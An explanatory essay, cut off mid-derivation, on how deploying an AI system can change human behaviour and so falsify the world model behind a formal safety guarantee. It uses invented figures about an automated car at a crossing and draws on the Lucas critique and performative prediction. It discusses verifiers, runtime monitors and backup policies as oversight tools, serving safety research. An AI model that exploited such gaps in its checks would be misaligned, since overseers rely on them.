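# When an AI system's own actions invalidate its model of human behaviour

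## What does a safety guarantee assume about the people around an AI system?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system will not cause certain harms, or that the probability of those harms stays below a stated figure. Engineers already use formal proofs in passenger aviation and on the railways, and programmers have formally verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4. Every such proof starts from a description of the system's surroundings, and its conclusion is only as reliable as that description. A flight controller's description is mostly aerodynamics, but much of the description for an AI system that drives through a town or sets prices has to be about people.

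Some people change their habits when they notice what an AI system does. The system's actions can therefore make a description of their behaviour false if it was based on observations from before the system arrived. Economists call a closely related problem the Lucas critique, an objection to predicting the effects of a new policy from patterns that held under an old one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues, sets out the best-known programme for guaranteeing the safety of advanced AI. Developers currently rely mainly on testing, in which they look for bad behaviour and patch what they find. The paper proposes instead to check a powerful system's outputs before they reach the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the outputs affect the world, a safety specification states mathematically which effects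 are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. Where a full proof is not feasible, the verifier may put a bound on the probability of failure.

The world model is there because the harms worth excluding are outcomes. Anyone can check a rule such as "never command more than a certain acceleration" against the system's outputs alone. "Never hit anyone" needs an account of what happens between a braking command and the spot where a pedestrian will be two seconds later. In symbols, let π be the system's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and let M be the world model. The verifier establishes that

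P_M(π violates the specification) ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest risk anyone is prepared to accept. The subscript M carries a lot of weight. The probability is one that the verifier computes inside the model, and the step from there to the probability of harm on an actual street is a further assumption, which the proof does not cover.

Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, grants this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but argues that the model has to be sound, not exact. A model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be accurate without specifying the temperature, and a proof that covers every value below 50 will cover the true one. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation. Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hard part was simulating the contact between the ball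 and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. It helps a great deal that rubber behaves the same way whatever the robot's strategy.

### People in the world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues accept that the world model will often have to include human behaviour, and they suggest using nondeterminism to include it without predicting what anyone will do. The modeller gives each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and the verifier must cover them all. This has the advantage of keeping the model interpretable, since an auditor can read a list of things a pedestrian might do and dispute it. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the model cover all relevant future effects of the system's outputs. They acknowledge that this is demanding where people are concerned,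 and note that a safety assessment of automated cars may stop being valid if human drivers grow more aggressive around the cars.

A small example shows what is involved. All its figures are invented. An automated car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting; call this an encounter. From records made before the car came into service, the modellers estimate that 2% of pedestrians step out in front of an approaching vehicle. When one does, the car fails to stop in time in 1 case out of 2,000. The risk per encounter is therefore

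0.02 × 1/2,000 = 1 in 100,000,

and the specification sets a limit of 2 in 100,000. The verifier passes the car at half the permitted risk. The behavioural model, meaning the part of the world model that covers what people will do, consists here of a single number, the 2%.

A more cautious modeller would replace the single number for the share of people who step out with a range. The proof still holds for any share from zero to 4%, because 0.04 × 1/2,000 is exactly the limit of 2 in 100,000. If the modeller allows for any behaviour at all, the worst case is that everybody steps out, which raises the risk to 50 in 100,000, and the car fails. To pass, it would have to miss its stop in no more than 1 case in 50,000, twenty-five times less often than it does now. A wide range protects against surprises but makes the proof much harder to get. Somebody has to choose the width, and past records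 of the crossing will suggest a share close to 2%.

People's ability to adapt is less of a problem for guarantees about software, because a proof about a program can cover every message an attacker could send. The main public programme in this line of work, Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, turned towards formally verified software in November 2025. ARIA (2025) explained the choice by citing the growing number of people who can mount sophisticated cyberattacks, the need to have an effect sooner, and the faster feedback that information technology gives. The guiding questions in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* still include how to widen the types of system that researchers can formally model.

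Ammann draws the boundary in a similar place. In her view, the approach suits domains with a solid scientific understanding. It is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual humans, unless something like the law of large numbers lets the modeller work with averages. She names electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates and chatbots as poor ones. But the law of large numbers only removes variation that is independent from person to person. One pedestrian is in a hurry and another is not, and over thousands of encounters the share settles near 2%. Averaging does not remove a change that affects everyone at once, as a new policy can. A controller that moves electricity prices may shift the habits of all its households in the same evening. So a grid can pass Ammann's test until the controller changes people's reasons for acting, and then fail it.

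Critics doubt that sound models of people are available. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper, commented under Ammann's reply that it was "risible" to call useful sound over-approximations feasible. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with him, asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology. The crossing suggests a partial answer. A sound model of pedestrians is easy to write down, since "anyone may do anything" is one, but it is hard to write one narrow enough for a useful car to pass.

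### The response map

Suppose the car goes into service and always gives way. Regular users of the crossing learn this, and within some months 10% of them step out in front of it. The risk per encounter becomes 0.10 × 1/2,000, or 5 in 100,000, which is two and a half times the limit. Over a million encounters that means about 50 collisions, when the operator expected 10 based on the proof and the specification allowed 20. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises has become false because the car did what the verifier had approved.

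Let D(π) be the distribution of people's behaviour when policy π is deployed, and call D the response map. Let π₀ be the way vehicles drove when the modellers collected their records, and π₁ the policy of the automated car. The records are evidence about D(π₀), but the risk on the street depends on D(π₁). Using D(π₀) in place of D(π₁) assumes that D is flat, at least between these two policies, so that pedestrians would behave the same way in front of either kind of vehicle. The proof does not state this assumption, which entered the model with the 2% figure.

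A mismatch between the behavioural model and the street can have other causes, which need different fixes. The model may have been wrong from the start. Perhaps the modellers counted only on weekday mornings, and the true share under the old traffic was always 6%. The model then never matched D(π₀), and a better count before deployment would have exposed the mistake. Or conditions may change for reasons unrelated to the car. For example, a school opens across the road, and more children step out in front of every vehicle. D itself has then changed over time, and new observations of the crossing will bring the model up to date, whoever is driving.

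The case of the pedestrians who learn differs from both. The count was accurate when the modellers made it, and it would have stayed accurate with no automated car in service. Ten times as many records under π₀ would only have made the 2% estimate more precise. The cases can be distinguished by asking what people would be doing now if the system had never been switched on. If they would be doing what they do now, the fault lies in the original model or in outside events. If they would be doing what they used to do, the system changed their behaviour. On a real street the causes mix, and separating them usually requires a comparison with a similar crossing that the cars do not use.

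Pedestrians may take more risks around self-driving cars. Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental-studies researcher, analysed the encounter in 2016 as a game of chicken. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* summarises his analysis. A person who steps in front of a human driver accepts a small chance that the driver is drunk or looking elsewhere. That chance is smaller with a car that reliably yields, so the person has less reason to wait. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity, which would slow the cars and might hold back their adoption.

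That result is about a model, but experiments give it some support. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, participants took more advantage of automated vehicles than of human-driven ones when crossing in front of the automated vehicles was less risky. Some said they crossed "without hesitation", and one did not wait for the blue light that signalled the vehicle was slowing down.

Pedestrians may instead become more cautious, however. Those surveyed in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* were mostly more cautious in front of automated vehicles than manual ones, apparently because they thought automated vehicles were more dangerous. If pedestrians at the crossing responded this way, the share might fall below 2% and the proved risk would be an overestimate. The same people might also start out wary and grow bolder with experience, and then an early measurement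 of D(π₁) would be misleading too. Both findings rest on choices in a study or answers to a questionnaire, and neither shows how large the shift would be at any particular crossing.

The other figure in the calculation, the car's 1-in-2,000 failure rate, is also unreliable because it came from people who stepped out under the old conditions, many of them by mistake. People who step out because they trust the car may leave it more room, or much less.

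### The allowance for model error

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues do not suppose that the world model will be perfect, and they give a formula for the damage that small errors do. Suppose that at each time step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The chance that it is right at the first step is at least 1−ε; the chance that it is right at the second, given that it was right at the first, is again at least 1−ε; and so on. Over n steps the model stays right throughout with probability at least

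(1−ε)^n.

If people's behaviour has a 0.1% chance of departing from the model at each step, the chance that it matches the model for 100 steps is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Adding the remaining 10% or so to the risk the verifier proved inside the model gives a bound on real-world risk, on the pessimistic assumption that any departure could end in harm.

The allowance gives a loose bound when the acceptable risk is tiny. At the crossing, an ε of 0.1% per encounter raises the bound from the proved risk of 1 in 100,000 to 101 in 100,000, about fifty times the limit, even if no pedestrian has changed their behaviour. The verifier can get a tighter bound by using the structure of the problem, as the calculation with the 4% margin did. An error in the estimated share of people who step out matters only in the 1 case in 2,000 where the car fails to stop.

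Adaptation causes a different problem. The multiplication requires the bound ε to hold at every step, whatever happened on earlier steps, though the errors at different steps need not be independent. The bound can fail once pedestrians have watched the car give way fifty times. Engineers also estimate ε by comparing the model with data, which they have only for policies that somebody has already run. Their estimate therefore measures the gap between the behavioural model and D(π₀), while the formula requires the gap between the model and D(π₁). The second gap can be larger by as much as the whole distance between D(π₀) and D(π₁), and collecting more data under the old policy does not reduce that distance.

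With the invented figures, a model that fitted the old behaviour almost perfectly would be off by 8 encounters in every 100 once the share had risen from 2% to 10%. With ε = 0.08, the formula gives 0.92^100 for 100 encounters, or about 0.02%, which is effectively no assurance.

The framework has a second line of defence, which does not depend on getting ε right in advance. Operators would deploy a system for a limited period, after which it would have to pass verification again or shut down. While the system runs, monitors would compare incoming data with the world model and hand control to a trusted backup if the two diverged. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but calls it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That seems too quick, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring is a way to check that.

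At the crossing, a monitor could detect the change in behaviour quickly if it counted people stepping out. In 200 encounters the model predicts about 4, and the changed behaviour produces about 20. Counting collisions would give far slower warning, since at a rate of 5 in 100,000 the first takes 20,000 encounters on average. Deciding what to do after the alarm is harder. The natural backup is a more conservative policy, under which the car drives more slowly and gives way sooner. Such a car will stop more reliably, which lowers the risk, but it may also lead still more people to step out, which raises it. The backup policy has its own value of D, and if no one has run it at that crossing, the records contain nothing about how pedestrians will respond to it.

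## Why do relations fitted to past behaviour fail when the policy changes?

Economists ran into this problem when they began to advise governments using statistical models. By the early 1970s they had large systems of equations, fitted mostly to data from after 1947, that forecast output, prices and employment a few quarters ahead fairly well. They also used the equations to compare policies that no government had tried. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the models' success at forecasting was no evidence that these comparisons were right.

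He argued that the true relations change when the policy changes, so the problem would remain even if economists had estimated them perfectly. At the pedestrian crossing, the corresponding change is from D(π₀) to D(π₁).

### The argument

The economists Lucas was criticising described the economy with an equation of the form

y′ = F(y, x, θ, u).

Here y is the state of the economy now and y′ is its state in the next period. The government sets x, which might be a tax rate or the quantity of money, and u stands for random shocks. The economist estimates θ, a list of numbers, from data. To evaluate a policy, the economist inserts the planned values of x and runs the equation forward. This method works only if θ stays the same whatever the government does with x.

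Lucas traced θ to the decisions households and firms make about how much to spend, build, produce and charge, which the equations summarise. Nearly all of these decisions depend on what people expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do. If θ stays fixed when the policy changes, people must still be expecting the old policy.

He therefore described policy as a rule instead of an arbitrary series of moves. The government sets x = G(y, λ, v), where λ is a set of numbers that characterises the rule and v is a random disturbance. The economy then follows

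y′ = F(y, x, θ(λ), u).

A change in λ now alters both θ and the path of x. The old method handles the effect on x correctly but ignores the effect on θ. Years of data under a single rule λ₀ can be used to estimate θ(λ₀), but not θ under any other rule without further theory. In the terms used for the crossing, λ corresponds to the policy π, θ(λ) corresponds to the response map D(π), and the modellers' 2% is a value of θ.

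Lucas assumed that people choose optimally, but the basic argument requires only that their behaviour depends on the policy. A pedestrian who grows bolder after months of watching cars give way need not be optimising anything, yet a relation fitted to her earlier behaviour can still fail. Optimisation matters when an economist wants to calculate the new θ, rather than only warn that it will change.

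Lucas also had to explain why the models forecast so well. He observed that forecasters did not, in practice, treat θ as fixed. They ignored older data, refitted their equations often, and shifted an equation's intercept when its recent errors all went in one direction. He compared this practice to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ drifts at random from one period to the next. A forecaster who keeps up with the drift will do well next quarter, but uncertainty about the distant future grows without limit. Lucas suggested that part of the drift was people adapting to changed conditions. Similarly, an operator who updated a count of pedestrians every week could predict next week's count very well, but would have no reason to trust the figure for a policy that no one had run.

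### Spending and investment

Lucas worked through three parts of the standard models, starting with household spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend in proportion to their permanent income, the level they can count on over the long run. They cannot observe it, so they estimate it from what they have earned. John Muth had shown under what conditions the best estimate is a weighted average of past incomes in which each year counts w times as much as the year after it. The right value of w depends on how much of the variation in income lasts. If most changes are temporary, w is close to 1 and incomes from many years ago still count.

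An economist could fit such a consumer's spending to past income very closely. Suppose the government now adds a fixed sum to the consumer's income and announces that the addition is permanent. Permanent income rises by the whole sum at once, and spending rises with it. The fitted equation treats the money like any other fluctuation in income, so its forecast of spending rises only gradually. With illustrative values of 0.95 for the discount factor and 0.6 for w, the forecast increase is 43% of the true one in the first year, 66% in the second and 79% in the third.

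The error dies away in that case, but Lucas showed that it can also be permanent. If the supplement grows by 3% a year, the same equation's forecast settles at about 41% of the true response. With other figures, it can settle above the true response.

Lucas's investment example involved larger errors. An investment tax credit refunds part of the price a firm pays for new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits with a model that treats every tax change as permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, to get firms to buy equipment sooner. A firm that expects the credit to lapse can buy a machine at a discount this year, and next year the machine will be valued without the discount. This gives the firm a much stronger reason to buy now than a permanent credit would.

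Lucas let q be the probability that a credit appears next year when there is none now, and p the probability that an existing credit continues. For a simplified industry that adjusts its stock of equipment within a year, he found that switching the credit on raises the desired stock in proportion to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d),

where r is the cost of capital and d the share of equipment that wears out each year. He used r = 0.14 and d = 0.15. If governments almost never offer the credit but keep it once it exists, q is near 0, p is near 1, and the expression is 0.29. If the credit keeps appearing and vanishing again, q is near 1, p is near 0, and the expression is 1.99, about seven times as large. A credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year gives 1.31, or about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. Lucas expected slower adjustment to shrink these ratios somewhat,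 but the error would remain large. It concerns the same credit at the same rate, and only the firms' expectations differ.

### The Phillips curve

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low and output is high. Many economists in the 1960s thought it meant that a government could get more jobs by accepting a little more inflation.

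Lucas had a different explanation for the pattern. When the price of a seller's product rises, the seller cannot tell at once whether demand has shifted towards that product or all prices are rising. It makes sense to treat the rise as partly a shift in demand and produce more. Inflation that everyone expected gives no such signal, so output responds only to the unexpected part of inflation.

Some invented figures show what follows. Let p be inflation and e the inflation people expect, both in per cent, and let y be the number of percentage points by which output exceeds its normal level. Suppose that

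y = 0.5 (p − e).

For many years the central bank has kept inflation near 2%, with accidental ups and downs, and people expect 2%. An economist with data on inflation and output, but not on expectations, will find the line y = 0.5p − 1, which fits well and is correct for those years. On this line, inflation of 6% goes with 2 extra points of output, so the central bank decides to raise inflation to 6%.

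| Inflation | What people expect | Output on the old fitted line | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 2% | +2 | +2 |
| 6% | 4% | +2 | +1 |
| 6% | 6% | +2 | 0 |
| 2% | 6% | 0 | −2 |

At first output rises as the bank wanted, because people still expect 2%. The gain shrinks as they revise their expectations and disappears once they expect 6%. The economist who refits the line will then find y = 0.5p − 3. If the bank returns to 2%, output falls 2 points below normal until expectations come down again. Lucas remarked that the Phillips curves of his day had roughly forecast the initial phase of the inflation then under way, but not the adverse shift in the curve that followed.

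In this example only the intercept moves. In Lucas's full model the slope depends on policy too, because it equals

b τ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here τ² is the variance of relative prices between markets, σ² is the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level, and b measures how strongly sellers respond when they believe their own price has risen relative to others. With b = 1 and equal variances, the slope is 0.5, as above. If the central bank becomes erratic and σ² triples, sellers learn that a rise in their own price usually reflects a rise in the general price level. The slope then falls to 0.25, so a surprise of the same size has half the effect it had before.

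Economists had tried to check for a lasting trade-off by including past inflation in the equation and adding up the coefficients, but Lucas showed that this check also fails. Suppose each year's inflation carries over 60% of the previous year's. The coefficients then sum to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the economist concludes that four extra points of inflation permanently raise output by 0.8 points. In the model that generated the data, they have no long-run effect on output. The check fails because the sum reflects how persistent inflation was under the old policy.

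### Autonomy, Goodhart and Campbell

Lucas did not claim to have invented the argument, and he pointed readers to earlier work by Frank Knight, Friedman, Muth, Jan Tinbergen and Jacob Marschak. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* also counts the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch among those who anticipated it. In 1938 Frisch wrote about the "autonomy" of a relation, meaning how far it would survive changes elsewhere in the system. Another Norwegian, Trygve Haavelmo, gave the standard illustration in 1944. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure precisely how a car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. The measurement is good enough for driving, but it doesn't explain the engine, and it will be wrong as soon as some part of the car changes. Marschak concluded in 1953 that forecasters can do without knowing the underlying structure as long as it stays the same, but that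 anyone advising on how to change it needs that knowledge.

Economists now call a relation like the fitted Phillips line a reduced-form model, because it describes a regularity without an account of what produces it. A structural model is built from quantities, such as preferences and constraints, that are meant to stay the same when the policy changes. Autonomy in Frisch's sense comes in degrees, so a relation can be policy-invariant (unchanged by a change of policy) for a modest class of policies and fail outside it.

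Two other "laws" often appear alongside the Lucas critique. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. He had in mind measures of the money supply that had tracked spending until central banks tried to use them to guide policy. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the same decade that the more decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Schools judged by test scores, for instance, may teach to the test.

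Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both concern an indicator that somebody uses, whereas the Lucas critique applies even without one. Nobody at the crossing is trying to control the share of people who step out, and no pedestrian gains by distorting it. If the operator rewarded its staff for low counts and they stopped recording some of the people who stepped out, the records would be wrong, as Campbell's law describes, and an audit would correct them. When pedestrians learn that the car always yields, their behaviour changes even if the records are accurate, so an audit would not help. Goodhart's own case lies between these two cases, because the indicator failed when banks and their customers responded to a new rule.

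### When the argument applies

The critique applies when people notice that a rule has changed. It doesn't apply to ordinary moves within a known rule, because the fitted relation already includes people's response to such moves. In the Phillips example, one accidental year of 3% inflation under the old regime raises output by half a point, as the fitted line implies. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha call an intervention "modest" if it is too small to make people revise their idea of the policy.

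When the car gives way one more time at the crossing, it is still following the same rule. But a software update that makes it give way every time, instead of four times in five, creates a new rule for anyone who notices. Daily commuters may notice within weeks, while tourists may never notice. A behavioural model could therefore stay accurate for tourists but become inaccurate for commuters, and its average accuracy would vary with the season as the share of tourists changes.

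Lucas also thought that how a policy changes affects how well economists can predict people's responses. If a government announces a rule and people understand it, an economist has some hope of working out how they will respond. If the change comes through a series of unexplained decisions, people discover it slowly, at first perhaps only as extra noise, and respond in unsystematic ways that are hard to predict. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them into their confidence. This is difficult when an AI system's policy is a large neural network, because its developers may not be able to state the rule in a form that anyone could understand. People will then learn it from experience, each at their own speed.

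Keeping a policy secret does not make the old relation reliable. Lucas accepted that his own theory could not forecast the effects of policies that work by fooling people, but he saw no reason to think that the fitted equation would do better. People may also respond quickly. An income tax surcharge that the government describes as temporary barely changes permanent income, so people keep up their spending, which immediately becomes a larger share of their after-tax income.

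Christopher Sims objected that permanent and wholly unexpected changes of rule are rare. People know that policy may change and attach probabilities to the possibilities, so they may have already allowed for a rule that appears new. Thomas Sargent found a related puzzle in 1984. If an economist's advice is likely to be adopted, people should have anticipated it in earlier years, and a model that assumed they did not was wrong from the start. These points make the contrast between behaviour before and after a policy change less sharp, but θ is still not fixed, because on either view behaviour depends on what people believe about policy.

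### Tests on economic data

The economists whose models Lucas criticised mostly answered him on practical grounds. According to the historian of economics Francesco Sergi, they argued that their parameters had stayed stable through the 1970s and that supply shocks were a simpler explanation for that decade's combination of high inflation and high unemployment. Several groups have tried to use data to determine whether θ moves enough to matter.

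The usual method is to find a date when the policy rule changed and check whether the behavioural relation changed too. *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?* (Farmer, 2002) explains the logic with a small model of money and prices. Suppose each period's money stock is μ times the last one, plus a shock, and the price level depends on the current money stock and on the price people expect next period, with weight a on the expectation. If people forecast correctly, the price level is proportional to money, with coefficient 1/(1 − aμ). With a = 0.5, a change in μ from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the coefficient from 1.43 to 1.82. A break in μ should therefore appear alongside a break in the price equation at the same date.

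Carlo Favero and David Hendry applied a test of this kind to the demand for money in the United States in 1992 and concluded that the critique did not apply there. Many others found the same. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence that substantiated the critique. Their own test on British money demand also went against it.

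A result like this may mean that people don't forecast as carefully as Lucas assumed. Farmer argues that people may forecast that carefully, but that some economies have many possible equilibria, and in those the link between the policy rule and the behavioural equation disappears. Or the test may be too weak to detect a change that did occur. Favero and Hendry found that their method could detect a violation only if the policy change shifted the average level of a variable.

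At least one study of tax credits, an example Lucas had used, found the instability he predicted. Dufour (1989), in *Investment, Taxation, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, fitted a version of the Hall–Jorgenson model to American data for 1956 to 1972 and tracked its prediction errors as the sample grew. He found a discontinuity in 1964–1966, which he linked to the first tax credit. After it, the model predicted too little investment, which was the direction of error Lucas had expected. This is a single episode, and those years also saw a general tax cut and the build-up to the Vietnam War, so the credit may not be the only cause.

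Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested both the kind of model Lucas criticised and the kind he recommended. They used American quarterly data from 1966 to 1997 and looked for breaks at dates when the Federal Reserve changed its procedures or its chairman, most importantly in late 1979. A model that predicted inflation and output only from their own past and past interest rates passed every test, with p-values of 0.19 or more, meaning that chance alone would often produce differences as large as those observed. Models derived from the behaviour of forward-looking households and firms failed at every date, with p-values below one in ten million for the simplest of them.

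The simplest forward-looking model fitted so badly that its inflation predictions were negatively correlated with actual inflation, and it failed because the average levels of inflation and output had shifted. But when Estrella and Fuhrer let the data choose the date of the break instead of fixing it in advance, the backward-looking model failed too, with a p-value of 0.019 and a break in 1983. These results therefore do not show that ignoring expectations is safer. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that whether the critique matters has to be tested for each model, and that a foundation in economic theory does not guarantee stability.

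Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, used a simulation to explain how the relations could look so stable if the critique is right. He built an artificial economy in which people look ahead, so that the critique holds by construction. He then applied the policy changes that other economists had estimated for the Federal Reserve. In one set of estimates, the Fed raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points after 1987. He scaled both figures up by about 30%, because the earlier rule would have let inflation run out of control in the simulation.

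Rudebusch simulated 5,000 histories for each combination of model and rules, each with 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one. He fitted a backward-looking model to every history and tested whether its coefficients differed between the two halves. He made detection easy, since people in the simulation recognised the new rule at once and the test used the true date of the change. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still finds a difference in 5% of cases. Across the forward-looking versions, the test found a difference in a median of 6% of histories and at most 15.8%.

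The coefficients changed only a little. In one of Rudebusch's smaller examples, the central bank roughly doubles its responses to both inflation and output, and the effect of last period's output on this period's falls only from 0.92 to 0.88. In a version where people are implausibly forward-looking, it falls from 0.65 to 0.37. Habits, contracts and slow adjustment account for most of what happens from one quarter to the next, and expectations of policy are only part of the rest. The coefficients changed more when spending was more sensitive to interest rates. When that sensitivity was about twice the estimated value, the test detected the change in up to 45% of histories.

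An earlier simulation by Jesper Lindé found significant shifts in the coefficients, although Rudebusch considers its model and policy rules less realistic than his own. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Surico and Lubik, 2010) examines a case that Rudebusch had removed by scaling, in which the central bank responds too weakly to hold inflation down. It finds that a change of rule then alters the size of the random errors as well as the coefficients. The standard tests assume that the errors stay the same size, so they can miss the change in the coefficients.

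A test that finds no change is weak evidence that a safety proof still holds. Suppose the proof holds only while at most 4% of people step out at the crossing, and the share rises from 2% to 5%. An engineer who watched 50 encounters and tested at the 5% significance level would miss that change about three times in four, even though the guarantee had already failed.

The other difficulty is the size of the policy change. The Federal Reserve's shifts changed how strongly it responded but not the general form of its rule, and most households felt them only indirectly, through prices and the cost of borrowing. Replacing drivers who sometimes did not give way with cars that always do is a larger change, and pedestrians can see it directly. Rudebusch warned that a fitted model that has held up through past policy changes may still be unsuitable for judging rules outside that experience, and the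 first automated car at a crossing is by definition outside it.

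## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

Almost fifty years before Lucas's paper, the economist Oskar Morgenstern made a similar objection to forecasting in his 1928 thesis. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the modern theory, begins with this thesis. Morgenstern argued that when a forecaster with enough authority publishes a forecast of the economy, people act on it and so change the outcome. If the forecaster publishes a new figure that allows for this reaction, people react to that figure too, and the corrections seem to have no end. He concluded that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone.

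### Can a public forecast come true?

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't influence events, from public ones, and asked when a public forecast can change events and still come true. They studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts in a paper published the same year. All three argued that a correct public forecast exists if people's reaction to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

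Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back the underdog, so for each point by which a forecast puts the candidate above 50%, half a point of support goes to the opponent. Publishing a forecast of 60% then lowers the result to 55%, so the forecast is wrong. But publishing a forecast of 56.7% lowers the result by 3.3 points to 56.7%, which matches the forecast.

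If the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will be correct once published. Let ŷ be the forecast, as a share between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) the outcome it produces. A correct forecast is a fixed point of R, a value with R(ŷ) = ŷ. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at ŷ = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. Since R is continuous, the difference must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1, and the forecast at that point is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

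The argument holds even if repeated corrections never settle on one forecast. Roger Buck thought it required them to, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood their theorem. Suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote when the forecast is 50%, and loses one point for each point the forecast rises above that. A forecaster who starts at 60% and keeps publishing the last result will alternate between 60% and 50% and never be right, although a forecast of 55% would be.

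Finding the correct figure is harder than showing that it exists. The forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, remarks that forecasters may therefore never find the figure. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) objects that Simon's proof rests more on assumptions about society than on mathematics. This seems fair, because the proof depends on R being continuous, and only evidence about people can show whether it is.

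There may also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each correct once published, whereas a forecast of 30% produces a probability of about 25%, and a forecast of 70% produces about 72%. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the resulting probability, the forecast would move towards 10% from any starting point below 60% and towards 90% from any point above. Accuracy alone gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% one, which makes a run likely. There is only one correct forecast if a change in the forecast always changes the probability of the outcome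 by at most a fixed fraction, below one, of that change.

When the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, policymakers impose social distancing and few people fall ill. Otherwise they do nothing and many fall ill. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because many infections are certain after a forecast of 50% or less and impossible after a higher one.

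A verifier can create the same kind of jump. At the crossing, the verifier passes the car if the behavioural model predicts that 4% of people or fewer will step out. The car then goes into service and the share rises to 10%. If the model predicts more than 4%, the verifier rejects the car, the old traffic continues, and the share stays at 2%. No prediction is correct, because any prediction up to 4% leads to 10% and any higher prediction leads to 2%.

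### Models that change their own data

Unlike an economic forecaster, who publishes one figure for everybody, a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person. These predictions can change both what people do and how they appear in the data. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

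Supervised learning normally looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data, where the loss measures how bad each prediction was. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and let D(θ) be the distribution of people's features and outcomes once someone deploys that model. This is the response map again, with a predictive model in place of the policy π. (Lucas used θ for people's behaviour. Here it describes the model, so its counterpart in his notation is λ.)

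Write L(θ, φ) for the average loss of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. The performative risk of a model is its loss on the data it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = L(θ, θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it brings about, which means that

L(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ L(θ, θ_PS) for every θ.

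If a bank retrains a stable model on fresh data, it gets the same model back, but repeated retraining may not lead to a stable model if the bank starts with one that isn't stable. In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

### A coin that reacts to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The coin can stand for a loan, with Y = 1 if the borrower repays. Let X be +1 for applicants with a good record and −1 for those with a poor one. The model predicts that an applicant repays with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is

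½ + μX + εθX.

μ measures how much the record matters by itself, and ε measures how strongly the prediction fulfils itself. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. With no model in use, 70% of applicants with good records and 30% of those with poor records repay.

The loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If the true probability is p and the prediction is f, the average loss is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The part p(1 − p) comes from the unpredictability of the outcome and remains even when the forecast is perfect. The part (p − f)² comes from error in the forecast. Substituting the two probabilities gives, for applicants with either kind of record,

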